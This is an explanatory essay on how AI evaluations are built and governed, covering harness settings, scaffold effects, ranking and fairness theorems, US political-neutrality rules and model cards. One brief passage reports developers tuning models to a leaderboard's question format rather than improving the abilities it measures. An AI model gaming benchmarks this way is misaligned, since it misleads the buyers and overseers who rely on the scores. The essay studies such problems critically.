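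The Commission replied to Corporate Europe Observatory that standards need industry, because turning legal duties into technical requirements takes people who know how the systems work, and because companies are the main users of the standards. Mueller and Yoo defend private standards on similar grounds. They concede that the people with the deepest expertise often have interests that differ from the public's, and that industry may capture the process. But they argue that critics should compare private standard-setting with regulation as it exists, not with an unachievable ideal.

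The failure of Do Not Track supports part of this, since a signal protects no one if the companies that receive it won't act on it. But the argument from adoption is weaker for JTC 21. Companies have a reason to use its standards, because doing so gives them a legal presumption of conformity. They would probably use a standard they disliked if they otherwise had to prove their compliance from scratch.

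The argument from expertise applies to both venues, and it is a good reason to give companies seats but not to hide who occupies them. Corporate Europe Observatory had asked for rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission correctly replied that such a declaration would exclude every company that makes AI systems. But Corporate Europe Observatory had also asked it to publish the experts' affiliations, which would exclude nobody. The Commission replied that it held no documents showing the affiliations, and that there was no overriding public interest in releasing supporting documents such as minutes. It added that someone would have to assess how disclosing the standards groups' composition would affect CEN-CENELEC's business model.

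The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). Two days later, the Ombudsman announced that she had nevertheless asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are made (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

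## What does an evaluation harness decide before any model is tested?

The draft European standard on risk lets a company decide how large an error gap between older and younger applicants it will accept, but the company still needs a test to measure the gap. For language models, that test usually runs in an evaluation harness. One of the best known is lm-evaluation-harness, free software from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), by its developers Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, calls the harness "intentionally non-opinionated" about what to evaluate, because people can use it to run any benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) on any model. The developers say they do have opinions about how to run each benchmark, and they supply default settings for all of them.

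### One question, step by step

Suppose a benchmark includes the question "What mainly causes the ocean's tides?" and offers two answers, "Winds" and "The Moon's gravity". Somebody has to turn this into a prompt, the text that the model receives. A question-only template looks like this:

```
Question: What mainly causes the ocean's tides?
Answer:
```

A lettered template also shows the options:

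```
What mainly causes the ocean's tides?
A. Winds
B. The Moon's gravity
Answer:
```

With the question-only template, the harness checks how likely the model is to continue with the words of each answer. With the lettered one, it checks how likely the model is to continue with "A" or "B". Biderman and colleagues found that the choice of template can change a score greatly. On a set of school science questions, Mixtral-8x7B scored 57 per cent with the question-only template and 81 per cent with the lettered one. The older GPT-NeoX-20B fell from 38 per cent to 27, when guessing would have earned about 25. GPT-NeoX couldn't follow the lettered format, so its score with that template hid nearly all of its ability to answer science questions.

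The harness can also put worked examples, often five, before the question to show the model what an answer should look like. Somebody chooses the examples and their order, and either choice can affect the result.

Next, the harness has to determine the model's answer. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The harness can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in "The Moon's gravity" to get the probability that the model writes that phrase. The products are tiny, so the software adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Suppose the total is -6.0 for "Winds" and -9.0 for "The Moon's gravity". The harness records "Winds" because it has the higher total, and the model gets no point.

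Longer answers contain more tokens, and nearly every extra token lowers an answer's total score. The harness can correct for this by dividing each total by the answer's length in bytes.

| Answer | Total log-probability | Length | Log-probability per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winds | -6.0 | 5 bytes | -1.2 |
| The Moon's gravity | -9.0 | 18 bytes | -0.5 |

Now "The Moon's gravity" has the highest score and the model gets the point, although the model hasn't changed. Dividing isn't always better. If the question had been about what causes most waves, and the model had given the same numbers, the raw totals would have picked the right answer and dividing would have picked the wrong one. EleutherAI's harness offers both scores, as well as a less common method that compares each answer's probability with its probability without the question, so that common phrases have no advantage.

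The harness can also let the model write freely and search the text for an answer, instead of reading probabilities. A rule that searches for "The Moon's gravity" would mark "It's gravity from the Moon" wrong. Biderman and colleagues warn that such rules can favour models that happen to write in the format the test's designers expected. Testers often have no alternative, because many companies that sell access to their models don't reveal the probabilities.

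Finally, the harness averages the results. If a model gets 600 of 1,500 law questions right and 120 of 150 astronomy questions, the average over all questions is 44 per cent, but the average of the two subjects' scores is 60 per cent. Averaging over questions gives law ten times as much weight as astronomy because it has ten times as many questions. This is the official method for one popular benchmark.

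When people disagree about such settings, EleutherAI follows whatever most developers of large models do. If developers don't agree, it uses the benchmark's official code, and after that it considers the habits of people who mainly test models. It puts developers first because they are harder to persuade, often don't let others run their models, and have "substantial social and political power within the field". This policy makes new scores easier to compare with published ones, but it also gives the companies whose models are being tested more say in the method than the people who test them. EleutherAI could have chosen to put the official code first.

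### Three scores for one model

In 2023, differences of this kind led to conflicting scores for Meta's LLaMA-65B. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ran a leaderboard using EleutherAI's harness. Its users noticed that the model scored much lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, than Meta's own paper had reported. To find out why, Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs that were all supposed to run MMLU.

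| Program | How it read the answer | LLaMA-65B | Falcon-40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark authors' own code | Compared the probabilities of the four letters | 63.6% | 55.8% |
| HELM, from Stanford University | Checked which letter the model wrote | 63.7% | 57.1% |
| EleutherAI's harness, January 2023 version | Compared the probabilities of the full answers | 48.8% | 52.7% |

LLaMA beat Falcon in two of the programs and lost in the third. The prompts also differed slightly, for instance in whether they named the subject. Volunteers then changed EleutherAI's harness to match the original code. Hugging Face has since archived the leaderboard, after testing more than 11,000 models. Biderman and colleagues say that while it was running, some developers trained their models to suit its question format instead of improving the abilities it was meant to measure.

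### How much the set-up matters now

Many current benchmarks test agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a web browser. An agent needs a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, records what the model has done and turns its output into actions. Testers must therefore choose a scaffold as well as a prompt.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, is a recent example. In July 2026, OpenAI complained that the official set-up lacked two settings, and that turning them on had tripled its model's score (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying so, but ARC Prize, which runs the test, found a similar effect in September with a newer OpenAI model (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). At the same level of reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent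 with the standard set-up and 98.6 per cent with an adapter for OpenAI's models. The standard set-up carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations.

ARC Prize published both scores, which seems right, because people may want either one. A customer who plans to use OpenAI's own features will care about the higher score. A researcher comparing models from several companies may prefer one setup for all of them, even though this disadvantages models that depend on such features.

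Other tests had mixed results. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on general office-style tasks, such as searching the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, changing the scaffold moved Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 percentage points, excluding runs cut short by a software fault, and GPT-5.5's by only 6. The scaffolds didn't all have the same tools, so part of the difference may come from the tools rather than from how each scaffold organised the work. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found swings of up to 27 points on customer-service tasks, but it used only 15 tasks, and repeating one run with identical settings moved the score by 13 points.

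In coding tests, the scaffold seems to affect token use much more than the success rate. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found differences between scaffolds of 0 to 8 points in success rates, most of which could have been chance, but up to a fortyfold difference in tokens used per solved task. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks, the scaffold explained 0.3 per cent of the variation in success, the model 2.7 per cent and the task 32 per cent. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), three current models also ranked in the same order in all three set-ups tried on AI research tasks.

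*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how well rankings from 22 agent benchmarks would hold up under other conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete systems, each a model plus its scaffold, scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the models alone scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Adding any number of similar tasks would have raised the model scores by at most about 0.1, because the main problem was that testers had tried so few scaffolds. A buyer can therefore rely on these benchmarks to choose a product, but some of them are a poor guide to which company has the better model.

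### Whose knowledge, and what the score is called

Some of these choices are technical, meaning that people who agree on a test's purpose could settle them with evidence. To decide whether to divide by length, for example, they could check which score better matches models' answers to the same questions in conversation. A value choice is one people would still disagree about after seeing all the evidence, because they want different things from the test.

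A technical choice can still affect people unequally. In the usual text encoding, a Hindi character takes three bytes and an English letter takes one. If a question offers "DNA" and a six-character Hindi word as answers, dividing each answer's score by its length in bytes counts the Hindi word as six times as long, rather than twice as long by characters, and so helps it more. Tests of the harness could show which method is better, but only if they include Hindi.

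Choosing the questions also involves value judgements. In *Global MMLU* (2024), Singh, Romanou and colleagues had people examine 2,850 MMLU questions and found that 28 per cent required culturally sensitive knowledge, such as familiarity with a particular country's customs. Of the questions requiring geographical knowledge, 84.9 per cent were about North America or Europe. The researchers also released a version in 42 languages, with the culturally sensitive questions marked, and found that models' rankings changed depending on which questions they counted.

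Better translation can't fix this, because a question about American law is still about American law when it's written in flawless Kiswahili. That doesn't matter if an American law firm is choosing a model, but it does if a Kenyan ministry takes the score as a measure of general knowledge. Later benchmarks have only partly avoided the problem. AfroBench covers 64 African languages, but according to Adan and colleagues, many of its tasks were adapted from English, so a low score may reflect a poorly adapted question rather than a weak model. IrokoBench used human translators, which reduces that risk.

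Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach make a more general argument in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). Nobody can observe an ability such as language understanding directly, so testers have to infer it from things they can observe. In choosing what to observe, they also decide, often without discussion, what "understanding" means. If they use MMLU, it means answering multiple-choice questions correctly in 57 subjects. In a 2025 paper, Wallach, Jacobs and colleagues recommend that testers write down the broad idea and their exact definition of it before building the test. People who have never written any code could then dispute the definition.

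A test can end up defining a concept, but this depends on how people describe the result. Someone who reports that LLaMA-65B answered 63.6 per cent of the MMLU questions correctly under the original code takes no position on what understanding is, whereas someone who says that it understands language better than Falcon-40B does. A harness can print the first kind of statement, but developers, journalists and officials usually need the second, because hardly anyone cares about MMLU questions for their own sake.

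### Setting the pass mark

Officials who use a score to make a decision must also choose a threshold. Suppose a regulator screens 200 models, 20 of which could help criminals break into company networks. It can investigate every model that scores above 40 per cent on a hacking test, or only those above 70 per cent.

| Pass mark | Dangerous models missed | Safe models investigated |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 | 60 |
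| 70% | 8 | 6 |

The lower mark prevents six misses but adds 54 false alarms, so it is better only if a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. A developer facing months of delay and a hospital that fears an attack may disagree about whether it is, and further testing would not settle their disagreement. This is the point Richard Rudner made about concrete ceilings, which philosophers call the argument from inductive risk.

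The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject a hypothesis. They can report how probable it is and let others decide what to do. EleutherAI's harness works in roughly this way, reporting a score with a margin of error and letting users set the pass mark.

Heather Douglas's paper *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) explains that this doesn't remove the problem, because scientists also risk being wrong much earlier, when they choose their methods and classify their evidence. In one of her examples, pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, and disagreed about which showed cancer. Counting the doubtful cases as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous than leaving them out would, and scientists make that choice before anyone discusses a legal limit.

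Harnesses also classify doubtful cases. Starace had to decide whether to count the runs cut short by the software fault as failures or leave them out. Counting them as failures halves the largest scaffold effect, from 28 points to 14. Similarly, if ARC-AGI-3 were a test of a dangerous ability and a score of 80 per cent triggered an investigation, GPT-6 Astra would have triggered one with the adapter but not with the standard set-up.

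The same setting can also be cautious in one test and risky in another. If a harness gives no credit for answers it can't read, a model may look worse at geography than it is, which mainly hurts its developer. In a test of hacking skills, the same rule may make a dangerous model look safe. Testers can reduce the problem by publishing the raw answers and the results under several settings, so that readers with different priorities can reclassify the cases. But agent tests are too expensive to run under every setting.

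### Who can run the tests

Anyone who distrusts a developer's settings could in principle rerun the test. Adan and colleagues investigated who can do so in practice. They asked who controls an evaluation's design and resources, on what terms testers can access those resources, whether they are adequate, and how independent the testers are as a result. They applied these questions to twelve African projects and to the roles of ten national and regional institutes in three joint testing exercises. Three researchers classified each African project separately and then resolved their differences.

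Adan and colleagues found that testers who designed their own evaluations but depended entirely on other people's computers or models never had more than partial independence. Only two projects were highly independent. Sunbird AI in Uganda tested speech recognition with a foundation grant, and SAfriSenti in South Africa tested how well models recognise sentiment in local languages, using its institutions' own hardware and some rented computing. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern partly follows from their definitions, since they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

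The barriers they describe are mostly about terms of access:

- Free computing credits expire. IrokoBench relied on five separate short-term sources, each with its own application.
- Testers usually see only a model's answers, which isn't enough to check some safety properties.
- None of the African projects had access to commercial models before release, so their results came too late to influence the developer's decision.
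- Grants pay for a single project, whereas monitoring new models needs a permanent team.

A shortage of hardware is not always the obstacle. One study of pregnancy scans from five African countries ran on a single consumer graphics card, but researchers in Barcelona designed and analysed it. The pattern also affects richer countries. In the joint exercises, Canada and Kenya both translated and analysed material, but neither is documented as having run models. The documents don't show whether either country wanted to do more.

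In the 2025 exercise on agents, the organisers used AI models to score answers automatically, and the scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kiswahili speakers in Kenya could have spotted many of the mistakes, but they hadn't designed the scoring. Free software such as EleutherAI's would let them write their own scoring rules, but they would still need access to a commercial model to test and money for computing.

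### What testers write down

People who can't repeat a test can still examine it if the testers record what they did. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a shared format for these records and a public database that covers more than 22,000 models. Each record must identify the model, the testing software, the source of the result and the score. Another field shows whether the model's developer or an independent party ran the test. According to the field lists in *Evaluation Cards* (2026), contributors must name the set of questions but may leave out the date of the test, the particular questions they used, the settings for generating text and the model's individual answers.

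Testers often leave out details of how they ran a model. On average across the database's 31 source formats, only 23 per cent of results include the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The name of the service that ran the model is missing from more than 98 per cent of all results, even though the same model can give different answers on different services.

Batzner and colleagues deliberately kept the requirements light because a strict format would have excluded most existing results. Compared with a strict format, this helps developers who disclose little, because their scores still appear next to well-documented ones, though readers can see which fields are empty. The database's content is neutral in one respect, because it accepts conflicting results without selecting one. For example, it can store both of LLaMA's MMLU scores with the reason they differ.

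The choice of fields is less neutral. A detail got its own field only if somebody was already reporting it, and most contributors thought it necessary and expected others to be able to supply it. For example, a record of whether native speakers had checked a translation might well fail the first condition, and would then go under "additional details" or be left out.

### How far a shared harness helps

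The strongest argument for a shared harness is that, without one, each developer can choose the settings that raise its own model's score. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), Stanford CRFM complained that developers were using non-standard prompts, and gave a Google post about Gemini as an example. For its own results, Stanford used the same simple prompts for every model and published all the prompts and answers. After the LLaMA puzzle, Hugging Face similarly argued that comparisons between papers would be impossible without open, standardised tests.

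This defence is right about arbitrary variation. If everybody uses the same template, no developer can gain an advantage by choosing a different one, and small laboratories don't have to write hundreds of tests. But the same settings don't affect every model equally, as the lettered template showed with GPT-NeoX. Biderman and colleagues point out that if that template had been the standard from the start, researchers might have concluded that GPT-NeoX's training data was worthless and wasted many hours of work and computing time on the wrong problem.

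A shared harness also helps outsiders check results, though a rerun may not match the original. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared the scores with Stanford's question by question. On one benchmark, about 92 per cent of the scores matched, which is what they would expect from randomness in the models' answers. On another, the two runs had used different questions because an update to the data software had changed the order of the rows. On a third, Stanford's records contained blank answers from the model Pythia, all marked wrong, but in the rerun it produced text and got some questions right.

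They could find these errors because Stanford had published every answer and Pythia's developers had released the model. When a developer never releases a model, outsiders have only the scores the developer chooses to publish.

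## Can scores for overall quality, fairness or political balance avoid taking sides?

Even if every developer released its models and every tester published every setting, somebody would still have to interpret the results. Buyers want to know which model is best, whether software treats two groups of people fairly, or whether a chatbot leans left or right. For overall quality and for fairness, there are proofs that no formula can meet every reasonable demand, so choosing a formula means favouring some demands over others. There is no such proof for political balance, and the arguments about it are mostly about who chose the questions and what counts as the political centre.

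### Overall quality

Stanford's HELM and several similar projects have ranked models by mean win rate, which is the share of rival models that a model beats on each task, averaged over all tasks. Because the method uses only the order of the models on each task, it can combine a test marked in per cent with one measured in seconds.

Suppose two models, A and B, take three tests. A wins the first two and B wins the third, so A leads by 0.67 to 0.33. Then models C and D join the ranking.

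| Task | Order of finish | Rivals A beats | Rivals B beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | B, C, D, A | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mean win rate | | 0.67 | 0.78 |

B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed any answers and A still beats B on two of the three tasks. C and D finished between A and B on the third task, so B's win there counts for more than either of A's wins. B's developer could have entered C and D itself to exploit A's weakness on that task.

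In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about elections that explains why a cleverer formula can't cure every problem of this kind. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply it to AI by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. If a rule looks only at the order of the models on each task, and there are several tasks and at least three models, it can't meet all of these conditions:

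- It produces a consistent overall ranking from any combination of orders.
- If one model beats another on every task, it also ranks higher overall.
- No single task settles every comparison by itself.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how those two compare on each task.

Mean win rate meets the first three and fails the fourth. To measure how much this matters, Zhang and Hardt took eleven benchmarks that use it and kept the top fifth of the models in each. They then searched for the weaker models that would most disturb the order of the top models if added. On more than half of the benchmarks, at least one top model moved at least half the maximum possible distance. Some of the lists were short, though (a fifth of 26 models is about five, so half the maximum distance is two places), and an ordinary leaderboard update doesn't add whichever models would disturb the order most.

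Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Arrow* that adding one model to a ranking can change the order of the others. They ranked the 15 models most accurate on a history test by a combination of accuracy, speed and output length. Adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, moved Claude-3-Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude's speed rank but not GPT-3.5's. They found similar reversals in 44 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

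Testers could instead compare models two at a time and choose the one that does better on most measures, so that a third model can't affect the result. But the results can then form a cycle. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each on two of the three measures.

Circles are fairly rare in practice, because real measures don't produce every conceivable combination of orders. The majority method gave a consistent ranking in 94 per cent of the 198,702 cases that Gordienko and colleagues examined. In cases with three measures, the ranking was always consistent when all three were versions of accuracy, and it was consistent 81 per cent of the time when they were accuracy, speed and length. So designers can often avoid Arrow's problem by choosing measures that agree with each other. But if they drop speed to get a consistent ranking, a hospital that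 needs fast answers loses information it wanted.

The theorem doesn't apply to a plain average, because an average uses scores rather than rankings. Each model's average depends only on its own answers, so C and D can't affect whether A is ahead of B. But averaging assumes that a point on one task is worth as much as a point on another, and it makes the overall ranking depend on the size of the gaps between scores. If A scores 90 on law and 60 on maths, while B scores 80 and 68, A leads by 75 to 74. If half of the answer key for the law test, which has four options per question, were random, A would still win on law, but by about 5 points instead of 10, and B would come first overall.

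Zhang and Hardt used noise like this to reorder the models on benchmarks that average scores. A test with a faulty answer key does deserve less weight, but the average also gives little weight to a good test on which all the models happen to score within three points of each other, even if that test covers the ability a buyer cares about most. The overall rankings changed most on benchmarks where the order of the models differed from task to task. A benchmark whose tasks all rank the models in the same order is very stable, but its tasks are nearly redundant.

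Arrow's theorem proves that every rule based on orders must break at least one condition, but not that all such rules are equally bad. Listing models alphabetically, for example, breaks the second condition, because a model called Zebra would come last even if it won every task. Mean win rate is imperfect too, but that doesn't justify ranking models alphabetically.

### Fairness

Now take a bank that uses software to flag loan applicants who seem likely to default. A harness could run the software on past cases from two groups of people and compare its mistakes. Four quantities matter:

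- The *base rate*, p, is the share of a group who default.
- The *false positive rate*, FPR, is the share of people who repay but whom the software flags.
- The *false negative rate*, FNR, is the share of people who default but whom the software misses.
- The *positive predictive value*, PPV, is the share of flagged people who really do default.

An applicant who would repay has good reason to want the false positive rate to be the same for both groups, since otherwise belonging to one group makes a wrongful refusal more likely. A loan officer has good reason to want equal predictive values, so that a flag means the same thing for everybody. But the four quantities are tied together:

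```
FPR = p/(1-p) × (1-PPV)/PPV × (1-FNR)
```

If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and FNR, this equation forces their false positive rates apart. With 1,000 applicants in each group, a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2, the numbers look like this:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who default | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Defaulters whom the software flags | 400 | 160 |
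| Repayers whom the software flags | 100 of 500 | 40 of 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Flags are correct 80 per cent of the time in both groups, but a reliable borrower in the first group is four times as likely to be flagged as one in the second. The bank could adjust the software so that both groups had a false positive rate of 10 per cent, while still missing a fifth of the defaulters. Then a ninth of the people flagged in the first group would be reliable borrowers, compared with a third in the second. Anyone who builds a harness that reports only one of these measures has therefore chosen one idea of fairness, and software that scores well on that idea may score badly on another.

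The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this equation in 2017, after a dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who didn't reoffend, Black people were about twice as likely as white people to have been labelled higher-risk. The company that sold the software answered that its scores predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups, and both claims could be true at once.

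*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey, groups such fairness theorems with Arrow's theorem, as results that force people to choose among properties they want. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the software never flags anyone wrongly. Otherwise, better predictions can still make it much smaller, so a bank can't use the equation to excuse poor software when it could have bought better. For example, if the PPV of the bank's software rose to 0.95 and it missed no more defaulters than before, the false positive rates would fall to about 4 and 1 per cent.

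It also takes the base rates as given, but the bank may not know them, because it can observe defaults only among people it lent to. If it used to lend only to the safest applicants from one group, its records will make that group look more reliable than it is.

### Political neutrality as a condition of sale

No equation defines political balance, but the US government requires it of language models sold to federal agencies. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), allows agencies to buy only models developed in line with two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity,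 equity and inclusion).

The order cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in its pictures. People who don't share the president's politics can also object to historically wrong pictures they didn't ask for. But the order's description of DEI also includes the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. Americans disagree about how much these concepts explain, so a model takes a side whether it treats them as settled fact or leaves them out. The order names no dogma associated with the right, so it isn't neutral on the question it regulates.

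It requires less than its wording suggests, because a developer may build in a partisan judgement if the user asks for it or can readily find out about it. Vendors can meet this requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), so "neutral" here partly means that any slant is disclosed.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), explains how agencies should apply the order. It repeats the second principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar document, instructions for users, and a way for users to report biased answers. They may also ask for the results of bias tests. OMB suggests pairs of prompts on political topics as one method, but does not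 prescribe a test or a pass mark. The guidance lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

Agencies have applied the principles differently. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) told its staff that agencies must enforce both principles when buying language models. In a memo on 20 October, the Pentagon called compliance mandatory but let each part of the department adapt the contract language, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

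The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, changed its mind more than once. Its March draft asked contractors only to make "commercial efforts" to comply with the principles, and its June draft removed that allowance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*. Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) describes complaints from technology companies, which had the principles among their main concerns. The final clause has been in force since 19 October 2026, though a formal rulemaking must still follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

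The final clause has mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and no longer bans "partisan or ideological judgments". Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. But the government may run its own automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and "other factors determined by the Government", and it may suspend a model at any time. The new wording is more neutral than the June draft's, but the government could suspend a vendor's model because of a test whose topics, midpoint and grader the clause doesn't specify.

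### How two companies test themselves

Two developers published tests of political bias shortly before OMB issued its guidance. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) checks individual answers for faults, while Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares answers to opposite requests.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500, in sets of five that run from strongly liberal to strongly conservative | 1,350 pairs, each asking for the same kind of help from opposing sides |
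| Topics | 100, from US party platforms and cultural disputes | 150, mainly from current US politics |
| What counts as bias | Five faults, such as presenting an opinion as the model's own or covering only one side | Unequal depth, engagement or evidence, with separate scores for refusals and for mentioning the other side |
| Main grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Models tested | Four of its own | Two of its own and four from rivals |

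OpenAI scored its models for political bias on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower. Strongly worded liberal prompts biased the answers more than strongly worded conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's real responses show signs of political bias. But most conversations aren't about politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a thousand were political, 0.01 per cent of all responses would be a tenth of the political ones.

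In Anthropic's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, Anthropic's two Claude models 95 and 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. Two rivals scored slightly higher than Anthropic's models, which is some evidence that Anthropic didn't rig the test in its own favour. But Claude ran with its system prompt, which tells it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 ran without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make a noticeable difference.

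Each company used its own model as the main grader. Anthropic checked its grader against GPT-5, and the two agreed on 92 per cent of individual pairs, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed on 85 per cent. This shows that the models grade consistently, but not necessarily correctly, since two models trained on much the same text could share a slant.

Where the graders did disagree, it was partly because they applied different ideas of balance. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the largest gap was for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A user who asked for an essay supporting her party's health policy and got only polite remarks would probably not consider that equal treatment.

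Both tests use American topics and an American midpoint. OpenAI says early results show the same kinds of bias in other regions. That may well be true, but the same kinds of bias can occur around a different midpoint. All the main parties in Britain support a tax-funded health service, so a British reader might find an answer lopsided if it gave equal space to abolishing the service. The pairs also cover only two sides, so someone whose views fit neither American party can't learn from these scores how a model would treat her.

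Equal treatment can also conflict with accuracy. Suppose one prompt asked for the evidence that childhood vaccines cause autism and another asked for the evidence that they don't. An accurate model would give far more evidence in reply to the second, and a grader looking for equally strong evidence would mark the model down. Anthropic wants Claude to be both accurate and even-handed, and the US order requires both truth and neutrality. Neither gives a formula for cases where the facts favour one side.

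### Testing a Chinese model

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it used for comparison. The government chose which narratives to look for, judged them inaccurate or misleading, and decided how to score the answers.

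CAISI's test didn't use a midpoint between two parties, because factual claims don't need one. A model's answer on whether Chinese troops killed protesters in 1989 shouldn't be a compromise between Washington's position and Beijing's. An American agency that plans to use DeepSeek has an obvious reason to want the test's result. But the narratives CAISI chose could reveal only Chinese government propaganda. A model that repeated misleading claims by American officials would not have scored any worse, so the result can't support a general ranking of models by political independence. An Indian or Brazilian ministry would want a test that checked for propaganda from both governments.

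### Can a model be politically neutral at all?

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that a model has to take some kind of position on any political topic, since even staying silent can favour a side. The people who train a model also have political leanings, which can affect it without anyone intending it. The paper also argues that judging whether an answer is neutral is often impossible in theory.

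This is a philosophical argument, not a theorem like Arrow's. Arrow listed his conditions and proved that no rule based on rankings could meet them all, so anyone who accepts the conditions has to accept the conclusion. People who disagree about political neutrality usually disagree about the conditions. Some think a neutral model should give each party equal space, and others think it should have no effect on the balance of opinion. A developer could come very close to meeting the first standard, but almost certainly not the second.

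*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* still recommends approximations of neutrality, such as declining to answer, presenting several reasonable views, and being open about a model's slant. Each has a drawback. A model that declines to discuss abortion can't help a student writing about it, and somebody has to decide which views are reasonable before a model can present them.

Another approach is to let users judge. Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors found that people overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. A small change to the prompt made many models take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted. This result shows that a slant need not be permanent, and relying on users has the advantage that developers don't set the midpoint. But the midpoint then depends on which users the researchers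 ask, and it shifts with public opinion. Users may also see bias in an accurate answer that they dislike.

Some models are more partisan than others, even though none can be perfectly neutral. Few people on either side would deny that a model that writes three careful paragraphs for one party's health policy and a few bullet points for the other's is less balanced than one that writes three paragraphs for each. Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions, so a critic who thinks its topics favour one party can replace the topics and rerun the test. Contractors can't do that with the government's tests under the GSA clause unless the government publishes them.

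## What does a model card schema record, and what does it leave out?

A US agency buying a language model has to ask the seller for a model card or a similar document. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They asked developers to publish one or two pages with every model they release, showing how well it works for different groups of people.

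### Results for each group

An average can hide large differences. A speech recogniser that gets 3.2 per cent of words wrong overall could be getting 2 per cent wrong for nine-tenths of the speech it handles and 14 per cent wrong for the rest, which comes from people with a less common accent. Mitchell and colleagues had real examples of this. Commercial face recognition systems had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, and she and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

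"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also calls for results for combinations of groups, and explains why with a failed lawsuit from 1976, in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others claimed that General Motors discriminated against Black women. The judges rejected the claim because the company had hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories. But the women were white and the Black people were men, so separate figures for women and for Black people would have hidden the problem.

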